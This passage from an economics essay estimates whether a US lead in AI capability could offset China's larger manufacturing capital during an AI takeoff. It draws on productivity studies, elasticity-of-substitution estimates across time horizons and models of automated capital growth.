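McElheran and colleagues estimated the effect of AI use on productivity in three ways. Comparing similar plants, they found that productivity was 1.33 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of AI use. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017, they found a loss of about 2 percent, and their third estimate was a loss of 44 percent.

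The 44 percent is hard to believe even for the small group of plants it describes. The estimate relies on whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Managers who did not name it ran plants that used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and were less productive. The method attributes the whole difference in productivity to that small difference in AI use. Working backwards, I find that a productivity gap of only about 5 percent between the two groups would produce the 44 percent. Some managers may not have named expertise as an obstacle because they had never considered AI, and their plants could be less productive for that reason. It is somewhat reassuring that McElheran and colleagues found no effect when they tested the method on two sets of plants where there should be none. They also say the result applies only to plants on the margin of adopting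 AI.

The smaller losses are more credible, and their explanation is plausible. Plants that used more AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Losses were concentrated in older plants, which also gave up practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to giving up these practices, though the calculation uses the same doubtful method. AI can destroy know-how as well as add it when it disrupts working routines.

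Among firms that survived, early users of AI later grew faster. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent from 2017 to 2021, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. In younger plants, labour productivity grew about 2 percent more for each standard deviation increase in AI use. These figures overstate the gains because they leave out firms that closed. AI users also bought robots, so we cannot tell from these figures what AI can do with unchanged machines.

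*Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a survey of Japan's machinery industry at the end of 2025, covers better AI than the earlier evidence but measures less. About 34 percent of workers used AI, which made them about 4 percent more productive, or 1.4 percent averaged over all workers. Research and development accounted for the largest share of AI use, so most of the gain is faster office work rather than more output from factory machines. People who had used AI for longer gained more, either because they had learned to use it or because those who found it useless had stopped.

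Manufacturers Alliance (2026), an industry association, reports that most American manufacturers are reluctant to build new plants because of tariffs and political uncertainty, so they are trying AI on the equipment they have. This is close to a test of changing know-how while machines stay the same. So far they use AI to improve quality, reduce waste and support decisions, one application at a time. But *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026) puts the share of facilities without AI at 87 percent, using a different Census survey from the one for 2021.

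### The gains counted in machines

A gain in output can be converted into capital in two ways. If a plant produces 10 percent more with the same machines and people, that is equivalent to 10 percent more plants, each with its own crew. This is the better comparison when labour and thinking are plentiful and only machines are scarce, because output then rises in proportion to machines. If a plant gets more machines but no more people, it needs a larger increase to achieve the same gain, and the increase depends on σ. With α at 0.4, the equivalents are:

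| Case | Time | Extra plants with crews | Extra machines alone, σ = 1 | Extra machines alone, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian textile plants, consulting | 1 year | 9% | 25% | 27% |
| Chinese steel plants, training | 2 years | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| Chinese steel plants, training | 20 years | 19% | 55% | 62% |
| Steel mill, all gains to mid-2001 | 4.5 years | 46% | 160% | 240% |
| Steel mill, unexplained gain only | 12 years | 61% | 230% | 450% |
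| US plants, one standard deviation more AI | 2021 | −1% | −3% | −3% |

The column for extra plants is the most reliable, since it needs no assumption about α or σ. The other columns use an average weight for the whole economy, which may be quite different from the weight for a steel furnace or a loom. The row for Chinese plants after 20 years also includes some newer machines. The American figure is a change in productivity, which equals the change in output if the plants' inputs stay fixed.

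Within five years, these gains were equivalent to having 8 to 46 percent more plants. None came close to the doubling of B that would offset a rival's doubled capital. But people achieved them with ordinary amounts of thinking, so they are not an upper limit for AI.

### Slack and borrowed knowledge

All the large early gains came in plants that had much room to improve. In the Indian plants, 19 percent of the workforce only checked and mended faulty cloth. The steel mill stood idle for more than a fifth of the time in 1997, partly because it shut down for maintenance one day a week. By 2008 it was running 96 percent of the time, so further gains of that kind could add at most 4 percent. The best factories of both the leader and a rival may already have as little room to improve.

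Most of the know-how was also already in use elsewhere. The 38 practices in the Indian trial were standard in America, Europe and Japan, the Italian managers copied what they saw in American firms, and the Soviet experts taught methods that Soviet mills already used. Only the steel mill found its own improvements. The cases therefore show how quickly a plant can catch up with best practice, but they are weaker evidence of how far it could go beyond that.

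Catching up could still be worth a lot to a country with many badly run plants. The Indian owners had not adopted the practices mainly because they had never heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. AI with a good consultant's knowledge could advise every plant in the country at once, instead of 28 plants near Mumbai. But each plant can make this gain only once, and a rival country with its own competent AI could make it too, which would leave the balance between the two countries unchanged.

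Choosing cases by their results is another source of bias. Hendel and Spiegel's mill is interesting because its output doubled, and few economists would write about a mill whose output stayed flat for twelve years. The Indian and Chinese studies are less prone to this bias because chance or delays determined which plants received the know-how. The short-run gains in those studies are much smaller, at 8 to 9 percent.

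Horndal's 2 percent a year may be the best guide to how much people can improve an already well-run plant by experimenting. That would add up to about 10 percent in five years. AI could plan better experiments and learn more from each batch, but it would still have to run them on a furnace that produces about 24 batches a day.

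## Adjusting for the time available

If the pipe mill suddenly had ten times as much thinking available, it could change its schedule within days and its control settings within weeks. Replacing its machines would take years, and inventing better ones could take longer. Each step lets thought replace a little more physical capital, so σ depends on how long the mill has had to adjust.

### Machines already on the floor

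The simplest account of the delay is the putty-clay model. Before the mill buys a machine, it can choose among designs that need more or less labour, energy or supervision, so the proportions of inputs are malleable, like putty. Once the machine is installed, they are fixed, like baked clay. So σ is zero for installed machines and takes its long-run value only for new ones.

The speed of adjustment depends on how fast machines wear out. *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand* (Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks, 2019) uses a putty-clay model of energy use to show that the elasticity approaches its long-run level exponentially, at a rate tied to depreciation. The pipe mill's machines depreciate by 10 percent a year. If the mill replaces them only at that rate, new designs make up 10 percent of its machines after one year, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten. With a σ of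 0.8 for new machines, σ for the whole mill is about 0.08 after one year, 0.33 after five and 0.52 after ten. The mill could adjust faster by scrapping working machines, but a country short of machines is unlikely to do that.

This model fits the use of energy better than the use of thinking. A furnace's design largely determines how much gas it burns per ton, but not how cleverly people run it. The steel mill that Hendel and Spiegel studied almost doubled its output with a furnace of the same size. Firms can therefore make some of the adjustment before they replace any machines.

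### Choosing a technique

In 2006 Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman proposed that firms choose a technique from a menu as well as the quantity of each input. *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2019) applies this idea to capital and labour. A technique is a pair of productivities, B for machines and A for the other input, and techniques with a higher B have a lower A. For example, the pipe mill could run its line close to the speed at which welds start to fail, with constant monitoring and correction. Each machine would then produce more, but an hour of monitoring would add less than an hour of ordinary planning does now.

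Suppose σ is 0.2 when the mill keeps its technique, α is 0.4, and cognition rises tenfold while the machines stay the same. With the old technique, output rises by 26 percent. Now suppose the mill can change its technique, and the menu always lets it raise B by 1 percent by lowering A by 0.67 percent. The best technique then has a B four times as high and an A 60 percent lower, and output quadruples. This is the Cobb-Douglas result, so the long-run σ is 1 even though σ is 0.2 for each technique.

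The result depends on the shape of the menu. León-Ledesma and Satchi derive the formula

σ_long = σ_short + (1 − σ_short)²/(1 − σ_short − η)

Here η measures how the rate of exchange between A and B changes along the menu. It is zero if the rate stays constant and negative if each further gain in B requires giving up more A than the last. With σ_short at 0.2, σ_long is 1 when η is 0, 0.56 when η is −1 and 0.43 when η is −2.

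A fourfold B is hard to believe for a mill that keeps the same machines. A machine that already runs 80 percent of the time can produce at most a quarter more by running longer, and its speed has physical limits too. So η is probably negative for large changes in a factory, which would keep the long-run σ below 1 until the mill can buy different machines.

Charles Jones suggested in 2005 why the menu of techniques might still produce a constant long-run σ. In his model, each technique uses inputs in fixed proportions, and firms discover techniques at random. If A and B come from independent Pareto distributions, in which very good techniques are rare but not vanishingly rare, the long-run σ is 1. Jakub Growiec later showed that Weibull distributions can give other constant values. These models explain how σ could reach 1, but they give little reason to think that it does, because nobody has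 observed the distribution of undiscovered techniques.

### Research on the scarce input

Over longer periods, research adds new production techniques. Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, from around 2000, concerns which inputs that research will favour. Inventors can profit from finding ways to save a scarce input, because it is expensive, or from making things that work with a plentiful input, because it has more users. When σ is below 1, the incentive to save the scarce input is stronger, so research mostly raises that input's productivity.

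For a leader with abundant AI and few factories, that means research into raising B, the response that Coey found missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. If firms learn over twenty years to make the same pipe with half the machines, an economist can describe this as either a high long-run σ or growth in B, but not both.

### The Le Chatelier principle

A firm's demand for an input responds at least as strongly to that input's price when the firm can adjust all its other inputs as when some of them are fixed. Paul Samuelson brought this general rule into economics in 1947, borrowing its name from a principle in chemistry.

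The mill's σ is at least as high when it can choose any technique as when it must keep its present one. Each case has its own curve of equal output, and the two curves touch at the present mix because the present technique is the best one there. Everywhere else, the curve for free choice lies on or below the other, because the mill can always keep its present technique. The free-choice curve therefore bends no more sharply than the other where they touch, and a gentler bend there means a higher σ.

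This argument requires the mill to start with the best technique for its inputs, and the old technique to remain available. It also holds only for small changes in price. After a large change, the long-run response can be smaller than the short-run response if, for instance, machines complement engineers at first and replace them later. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1996 that the principle holds for changes of any size when the inputs are complements throughout or substitutes throughout.

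The leader's output doesn't depend on that last condition. A wider choice of techniques can never lower the most that a mill can produce with given amounts of machines and thinking. The principle does not cover temporary measures, such as skipping maintenance to produce more for six months. A comparison that includes such measures could make short-run substitution look easier than it is.

### Does σ reach 1 in the long run?

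León-Ledesma and Satchi built technique choice into a model of the American economy and compared it with data from 1948 to 2013. They assumed, rather than estimated, that σ is 0.1 to 0.3 for a fixed technique and 1 in the long run. They did estimate the cost of changing technique. Changing the ratio of A to B by 1 percent within a quarter costs about 0.1 percent of that quarter's output, and the cost rises roughly with the square of the change.

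That cost determines how fast σ rises. If σ is 0.2 for a fixed technique, their equations imply that it reaches about 0.4 one year after a small, permanent change in prices, 0.6 after two years and 0.9 after five. σ rises much faster than in the putty-clay model because here a firm can change its technique by giving up some output, without waiting for machines to wear out.

León-Ledesma and Satchi also simulated data from the model and estimated σ from them with an ordinary regression. The result was 0.6, within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that they report for studies of American time series. Published estimates could therefore be averages taken partway through a slow rise to 1, but the exercise shows only that such a rise is compatible with the estimates. They chose 1 because capital and labour have received roughly constant shares of income in the long run. Shares would also stay constant with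 a lower σ if technical progress raised only A, an assumption they find hard to justify in theory.

Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, estimated the long-run value instead of imposing it. Their working paper, *The substitution elasticity, factor shares, long-run growth, and the low-frequency panel model*, gives the details. It uses data on 35 American industries from 1960 to 2005 and relates growth in the ratio of capital to output to growth in the relative price of capital. A filter, which is a weighted moving average over seven years, separates slow movements in the data from fast ones:

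| Movements kept in the data | σ between capital and labour |
|---|---|
| Cycles shorter than eight years | 0.19 |
| All | 0.23 |
| Cycles of eight years or longer | 0.41 |

The margin of error for the last figure is about 0.03, so the data reject a σ of 1 for these cycles. The long-run estimate is about twice the short-run one.

The conflict with León-Ledesma and Satchi is smaller than it looks. In an eight-year cycle, prices rise for about four years and then fall again, so firms never complete their adjustment. León-Ledesma and Satchi's equations give a σ of only about 0.35 for such a cycle, but about 0.7 for a 20-year cycle. Chirinko and Mallick's data contain both long and short cycles, so their estimate of 0.41 is still lower than the model implies.

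Chirinko and Mallick also found that σ hardly changed when they set the filter to keep only cycles longer than ten or twenty years. But a seven-year average can barely distinguish those settings, and by their own calculations the filter weights slow movements almost identically in each case, so this isn't good evidence that σ stops rising after eight years. Their method also relies on the price of capital, which in Ruzic's work gives lower values of σ than wages do. Their estimate is a reasonable guide to what industries can do in about a decade, but it doesn't show what happens over several decades.

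### Energy over months and decades

Economists have measured how substitution differs between time horizons best for energy, because oil shocks changed its price suddenly and by large amounts. Using annual postwar American data, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, estimated σ between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour at 0.004, with a standard error of 0.013. This means that within a year, the economy used energy and the other inputs in practically fixed proportions.

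They choose the σ for which technology changes most smoothly. A higher σ would require implausible jumps in productivity whenever the price of oil moved. The main evidence is visible without the model. Energy's share of American income rose and fell almost in step with the price of energy. The share was about 3 percent in 1949, rose sharply with the oil shocks of the 1970s and fell steeply from 1981 to the late 1990s.

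Over the whole period, however, the share had no obvious trend. A σ of 1 would produce the same long-run result, and Hassler and colleagues do not rule out that value for the very long run. They attribute the adjustment to research, which apparently shifted from saving capital and labour to saving energy after the oil shocks. Energy productivity started to grow much faster then, and the productivity of capital and labour tended to grow more slowly when energy productivity grew faster.

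Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson keep this account in later work. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021) again finds a very low short-run elasticity and significant long-run substitution, and *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) extends the model to the whole world. They estimate the short-run elasticity directly but infer the long-run substitution from a model of research and from the stability of energy's share.

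The years in between matter most for a takeoff, and the evidence for substitution over that period is less encouraging. CERE's *New paper on the effects of energy price shocks* describes a study of Swedish manufacturing firms from 2004 to 2022. Their demand for electricity and fuel was inelastic (a 1 percent rise in price reduced use by less than 1 percent) both immediately after a price change and over the next five years, and they generally did not switch between the two. This is compatible with some substitution, but not with σ quickly rising well above 1.

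Assuming the long-run value of σ from the start can cause large errors. Casey's *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* shows that the Cobb-Douglas function common in climate economics overstates how much a given path of energy taxes would reduce total energy use. A takeoff model that sets σ to 1 in its first year would similarly overstate how easily knowledge can replace machines early on.

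### Germany without Russian gas

The opposite mistake is to apply a value estimated for a single plant over a few days to a whole economy over a year. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas. In March 2022 the head of the chemical company BASF warned that losing that supply could destroy the German economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast that output would fall by 6 to 12 percent. Russia cut deliveries from June and stopped its direct pipeline flows at the end of August.

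Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compare the forecasts with what happened. German gas use fell by about 20 percent between July 2022 and March 2023, and industrial use fell by 26 percent. The economy shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production fell by up to 20 percent in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass, but total industrial production declined only slightly.

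Moll and colleagues were defending their own forecast of a 1 to 3 percent loss. They acknowledge that actual growth doesn't show how much output Germany lost, because nobody can observe how its economy would have done with Russian gas. Still, a 12 percent loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent, which is absurd. But GDP leaves out some of the cost, because paying more for imported energy also made Germans poorer.

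Industry leaders may have been right that their own plants could hardly replace gas, but some firms found ways to do it, and at least one switched a glass furnace from gas to oil. Others imported products such as ammonia that take a lot of gas to make. Germany also bought gas from other countries, some of it through Dutch terminals for liquefied gas.

Even a tiny σ makes a large difference here because gas was only about 1 percent of German spending. Moll and colleagues calculate the loss of output from a 20 percent loss of gas at different values of σ. The CES formula gives very different results for the same loss of machines, with α at 0.4:

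| σ | Output loss from 20% less gas | Output loss from 20% fewer machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 8.5% |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.05 removes almost nine tenths of the damage from losing gas but only a fifth of the damage from losing machines. So Germany's experience of losing gas is not a reason to expect that a country could do without factories as easily.

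Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the lower forecasts proved right but adds that they assumed good policy. Firms use less of a scarce input when its price rises and they can profit by saving it. A government that controls prices or rations inputs during a crisis could weaken that incentive, and two governments in an arms race might well do both.

### How far the energy parallel goes

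The energy evidence shows that the elasticity of substitution (σ) can be near zero within a year even when a great deal of substitution happens over decades. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that uses the same σ for both periods. But the energy evidence does not provide estimates of σ for knowledge and machines.

Germany could import gas, or products made with it, because other countries had some to sell. A country that needs drones during a conflict may be unable to buy them or the machine tools to make them. The longer adjustment is an even worse match, because firms saved energy largely by investing in physical capital, such as more efficient furnaces, engines and buildings. The leader in a takeoff is short of physical capital itself, and can't get around that shortage by buying new equipment quickly.

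The parallel with energy is too pessimistic in one respect. An installed engine needs a certain amount of fuel however skilled its owner is, but an installed machine can work with better plans the next day. So for small changes in the mix, σ between knowledge and machines is probably higher than σ for energy in the first year.

### Whether AI shortens the adjustment

These time scales come from economies in which people did the thinking. AI could shorten every redesign or planning step, but tooling, construction and testing require physical work, which takes time.

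Suppose the pipe mill needs 24 months to change to a new technique: 10 for design and planning, and 14 for making, installing and testing the new tools. AI that does the thinking ten times as fast would reduce the total to 15 months, and infinitely fast AI would reduce it only to 14. A change that needs only new control software might take six months, five for thinking and one for trials on the line. The same tenfold speedup would reduce that to a month and a half. AI therefore speeds up the quick adjustments most, and raises σ within the first year more than it shortens the wait for new machines.

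Far more planning could also shorten some of the physical work. The mill could look for techniques that its existing tools can handle, or prepare several conversions at once so that its machine shop never waits for drawings. Better simulations would reduce the number of trials. These measures help most where engineers used to be the bottleneck, and least where a single machine shop has to make every part.

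People can also slow the change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI raised workers' productivity by 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, but that traditional companies often hardly reorganised despite such gains. Open-source programmers, who have fewer managers to persuade, shifted time from managing projects to writing code. A factory run mostly by AI might reorganise faster than either, though nobody has yet measured this. Most economic models are little help because they compare conditions before and after a change and leave out the transition.

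Directed research should also speed up. If ten times the cognition makes industrial research 2.5 to 4 times as fast, as suggested earlier, ten years of that research would take 2.5 to 4 years. Results that can be used on existing machines could then arrive within the takeoff window.

### Ranges for σ by horizon

No study has estimated σ between cognition and physical capital separately for different horizons, so the following ranges are judgements. They apply to moderate changes, up to about a tenfold increase in cognition.

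| Time allowed | σ between cognition and physical capital | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 0.1 to 0.4 | Judgement, from energy and from short-run values in models of capital and labour |
| One to five years | 0.3 to 0.8 | Judgement, from long-run values reduced for incomplete adjustment |
| Beyond ten years | 0.6 to 1.1 | Judgement, from estimates for skilled work and intangible capital |

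The longest horizon has the most evidence. Most estimates for skilled work and intangible capital use a decade or more of data, and they suggested ranges starting at 0.7. Chirinko and Mallick's estimate of 0.41 for capital and labour is a reason to extend the range down to 0.6 and to consider the lower half more likely for factories.

There are several ways to reduce the long-run range for a period of one to five years. Chirinko and Mallick's short-run estimate is about half their long-run one, and applying that ratio to the long-run range gives 0.3 to 0.5. The putty-clay calculation gives 0.25 to 0.45 after five years. León-Ledesma and Satchi's faster adjustment gives 0.4 after one year and 0.9 after five, but it assumes that σ eventually reaches 1. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 covers most of these results and leaves some room for AI to speed up redesign. The top of the range is plausible only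 towards the end of the five years.

The first-year range is the least certain. Its lower end reflects the near-zero estimates for energy and the values of 0.1 to 0.3 that León-Ledesma and Satchi assume for a fixed technique. The upper end allows for AI that can rewrite a factory's schedules and control software within weeks.

Improvements in B from new research are additional to the values for the first two horizons. The estimates beyond ten years already include some of the gains from research done while the data were accumulating, so adding a full allowance for B would count those gains twice.

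## Applying the estimates to a takeoff of one to five years

Whether better AI can make up for fewer factories depends on the capital gap m, the lead in cognition, the weight α on physical capital, and σ. Current data give rough values for the first two. The United States is the leader here because it has the best AI models, and China is the rival because it has the larger industrial base.

### The gap in factories

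*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) cites official figures for 2022, when American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value added with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. China's official statistics put its manufacturing that year at about 28 percent of GDP, or roughly $5 trillion at market exchange rates. That is about 1.9 times American value added, so m is about 2 if a dollar of capital produces as much in both countries.

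A gap of 2 is probably too low for a contest over physical goods. Many goods cost less in China, so a dollar of output there represents more goods, and a gap of 3 would be a reasonable way to account for this. The gap also varies greatly between industries. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year and the United States about 80 million, a ratio of more than 12.

### The lead in thinking

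If the rival's AI is as good today as the leader's was some months ago, the leader's advantage is the growth in cognition since then:

lead = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag behind US models range from almost nothing to more than a year. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, a 2.7 percent difference in performance, citing Stanford University's AI Index. But a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four months in 2026, which is a rough proxy for the Chinese lag because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

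The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated from the trend that the later and larger Kimi K3 was six months behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

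The doubling time from scaling01 is about four months, but it is for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, not the amount of thinking available. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold a year, which implies a similar doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Lag in months | Lead, doubling every 4 months | Lead, doubling every 2 months |
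|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| scaling01, trend | 6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 3.4 | 11 |
| CAISI | 8 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Ahmed, possible future lag | 9 | 4.8 | 23 |
| Epoch AI, largest since 2023 | 14 | 11 | 128 |

A fourfold lead is a reasonable central value. The last column shows what the same lags would mean if AI progress became twice as fast during the takeoff. If the leader also had five times the rival's chips to run its models on, a fourfold lead would become twentyfold.

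The lag could also change. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that part of China's AI capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If American companies stopped these leaks, the lag would probably grow.

### Where the result changes

Suppose the takeoff has given the rival 10 times the base-year cognition and the leader 40 times. Rearranging the two-rival condition gives the largest capital gap that the leader can offset:

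m^ρ = 1 − [(1 − α)/α](c^ρ − q^ρ)

With α = 0.4 and σ = 0.7, ρ is −0.43. The rival's term, c^ρ, is then 0.373 and the leader's, q^ρ, is 0.206. Their difference, multiplied by 1.5, is 0.25, so m^ρ is 0.75 and m is 1.96, which means the leader could match a rival with almost twice as many factories.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the rival at 10 times base-year cognition. An α of 0.52 is Jones and Tonetti's latest figure for motor vehicles, and 0.67 is the value when manual workers are held fixed along with machines.

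| Lead | α | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ needed to offset m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 11 | 89 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In the central case, the result flips at σ = 0.70. With a gap of 3, it would flip at 0.79, and with a gap of 10, as in steel, it would flip at slightly more than 1.

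For the first year, the suggested range for σ was 0.1 to 0.4. In that range, a fourfold lead offsets a capital gap of at most 3 percent, and a twentyfold lead offsets no more. For one to five years, the range was 0.3 to 0.8, so σ could reach the threshold of 0.70, though only in the upper part of the range. At the midpoint of 0.55, the lead offsets a 1.2-fold capital gap, and the leader produces about 70 percent as much as a rival with twice its capital.

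The weight on physical capital, α, matters about as much as the size of the lead. Increasing α from 0.4 to 0.52 raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.81, whereas making the lead five times as large lowers it only to 0.64. If α is 0.67, a fourfold lead is not enough at any σ in the range for one to five years. The gap would then include manual workers, and China has many more of them.

The timing of the comparison has an even larger effect. With σ at 0.7 and α at 0.4, a fourfold lead in cognition offsets a 13-fold gap in physical capital if the rival has its base-year level of cognition. The gap it can offset falls to 2.0-fold if the rival has 10 times that level, and to 1.3-fold if it has 100 times. At the 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort, the rival would go from 10 to 100 times in about nine months. The leader's advantage could therefore fade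 within a year or two even if the rival never catches up in AI.

At a lower σ, the leader could match a rival that had twice as much capital only if the leader's machines were more productive. Their productivity, B, would have to be 1.86 times the rival's at σ = 0.4, 1.63 times at 0.5 and 1.33 times at 0.6. Human know-how has produced gains of 8 to 46 percent within five years, but the rival can learn the same methods. If AI research doubles B every three to ten years and the rival follows eight months behind, the leader's machines would be only 5 to 17 percent more productive at any time.

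### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar expect much larger gains before robots replace manual workers. In a first stage, which they call AI-directed human labour, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises them in real time. AI also uses the recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

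| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose thinking is no longer needed take up physical work |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. They call the work a rough research note and are uncertain about the size of each gain.

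Suppose machines stay fixed and a tenfold rise in output comes entirely from substituting cognition for them. With α at 0.4, the ceiling formula then requires σ/(1 − σ) to equal log 10/log 2.5, or 2.51, so σ must be 0.72 even with unlimited cognition. With a hundredfold increase in cognition, σ must be 0.85. At σ = 0.6, unlimited cognition could raise output only fourfold, and B would have to rise 2.5-fold to make up the difference. At σ = 0.4, the highest value suggested for the first year, B would have to rise more than fivefold.

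Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each one raises output in proportion. Twice as many workers, each twice as good, amount to four times the labour. If σ between capital and labour is 0.5 and machines are fixed, four times the labour raises output only 1.8-fold. With the factor of 3 for better organisation, output rises 5.5-fold.

That factor of 3 is probably too high as well. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series in which Binder sets out his calculations, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap. The rest reflects things like pricing, location and errors in the data. Replacing the factor of 3 with the resulting gain of about 17 percent reduces the total to 2.1. Davidson and Hadshar have AI bring firms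 to a level above the 90th percentile, but that explains only part of the difference between the two estimates. Well-run firms may also have better workers, in which case the first two factors partly count the same gain.

The increase could be larger than this where machines sit idle. A factory that works one shift a day could double its workforce and run a second shift, which would double its machines' working hours. The third factor would then apply in full, and the total would be 3.3 with the smaller gain from organisation and 8.6 with the larger one. A steel mill that already runs around the clock cannot add a shift. For plants that are already busy, a twofold to fivefold increase therefore seems more likely than a tenfold one. A figure close to ten requires a lot of idle equipment and very large gains from management.

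Even a tenfold gain might not settle the contest, because the rival's workers can follow instructions from AI too. Suppose the leader's output rises tenfold at a steady rate over three years, and the rival makes the same gain eight months later. While both are growing, the leader is ahead by a factor of 10^(8/36), or 1.7. If the total gain is instead a factor of 2.1 to 8.6, the lead is a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. These leads are all smaller than the twofold gap in capital, and they disappear once both countries have made the full gain.

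### When capital can grow

Within five years, the amount of capital could also change. Binder estimates that an automated economy could double about once a year, using John von Neumann's calculation of the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of repairs, and requires 67 cents' worth of machines and buildings. The remaining 40 cents can pay for new capital, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.40/0.67, or about 0.6 a year. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once. Growth here is continuous, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

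Each added cost lowers the rate:

| Assumptions, added one after another | Growth per year, some downtime | Growth per year, no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI do all work for free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| The economy has to build the robots and computing hardware | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 0.95 |
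| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The fourth row corresponds to two doubling times, 1.2 years and nine months, and the last row to 2.2 years and 1.2 years. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar result from the American manufacturing figures. Capital worth $5.4 trillion that produces $2.6 trillion a year could reproduce itself in about two years, and they expect AI management and continuous operation to cut this to about one year.

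This growth does not depend on a high σ. The main calculation keeps today's production methods, with fixed proportions between machines and materials. Growth speeds up because a shortage of workers no longer limits it. A low σ therefore limits what the leader can do with its existing factories, but not how fast it can build more once robots can do the work.

The calculation assumes full automation. If robots cannot yet do some essential task, people have to do it, although Binder argues that workers freed from other tasks could fill such gaps for a long time. The calculation also assumes that the economy already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of American output today to 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent.

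The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one mix to the other. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, take four to five years to double in the most plausible cases, and about half as long to double again. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because most of them either serve current needs or are houses and shops.

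Four to five years may be too pessimistic for an arms race, since drones need machine tools and electronics more than a doubled power supply. But machines used to make drones can't make more machines at the same time, so a country that arms early grows more slowly.

### Closing the gap

Let the leader's capital start at 1 and grow at the rate g_L, while the rival's starts at m and grows at g_R. After t years they are e^(g_L × t) and m × e^(g_R × t). The two are equal when

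t = ln(m)/(g_L − g_R)

Only the difference between the growth rates matters, not how fast both countries grow. In years, for some combinations based on Binder's figures:

| Leader's growth | Rival's growth | What the difference could reflect | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.05 | The rival has not automated | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | The rival reinvests only half its output | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
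| 0.95 | 0.59 | The leader's machines never stop | 1.9 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.59 | 0.32 | The rival consumes more | 2.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.59 | 0.49 | A small advantage in efficiency | 6.9 | 11 | 23 |

These times exclude the transition to the fastest-growing mix, so even a gap of 2 would often last beyond the takeoff window. The second and fourth rows also apply with the roles reversed. Reinvestment is a political choice as much as a technical one, and a rival that saves more than the leader would widen the gap despite having worse AI.

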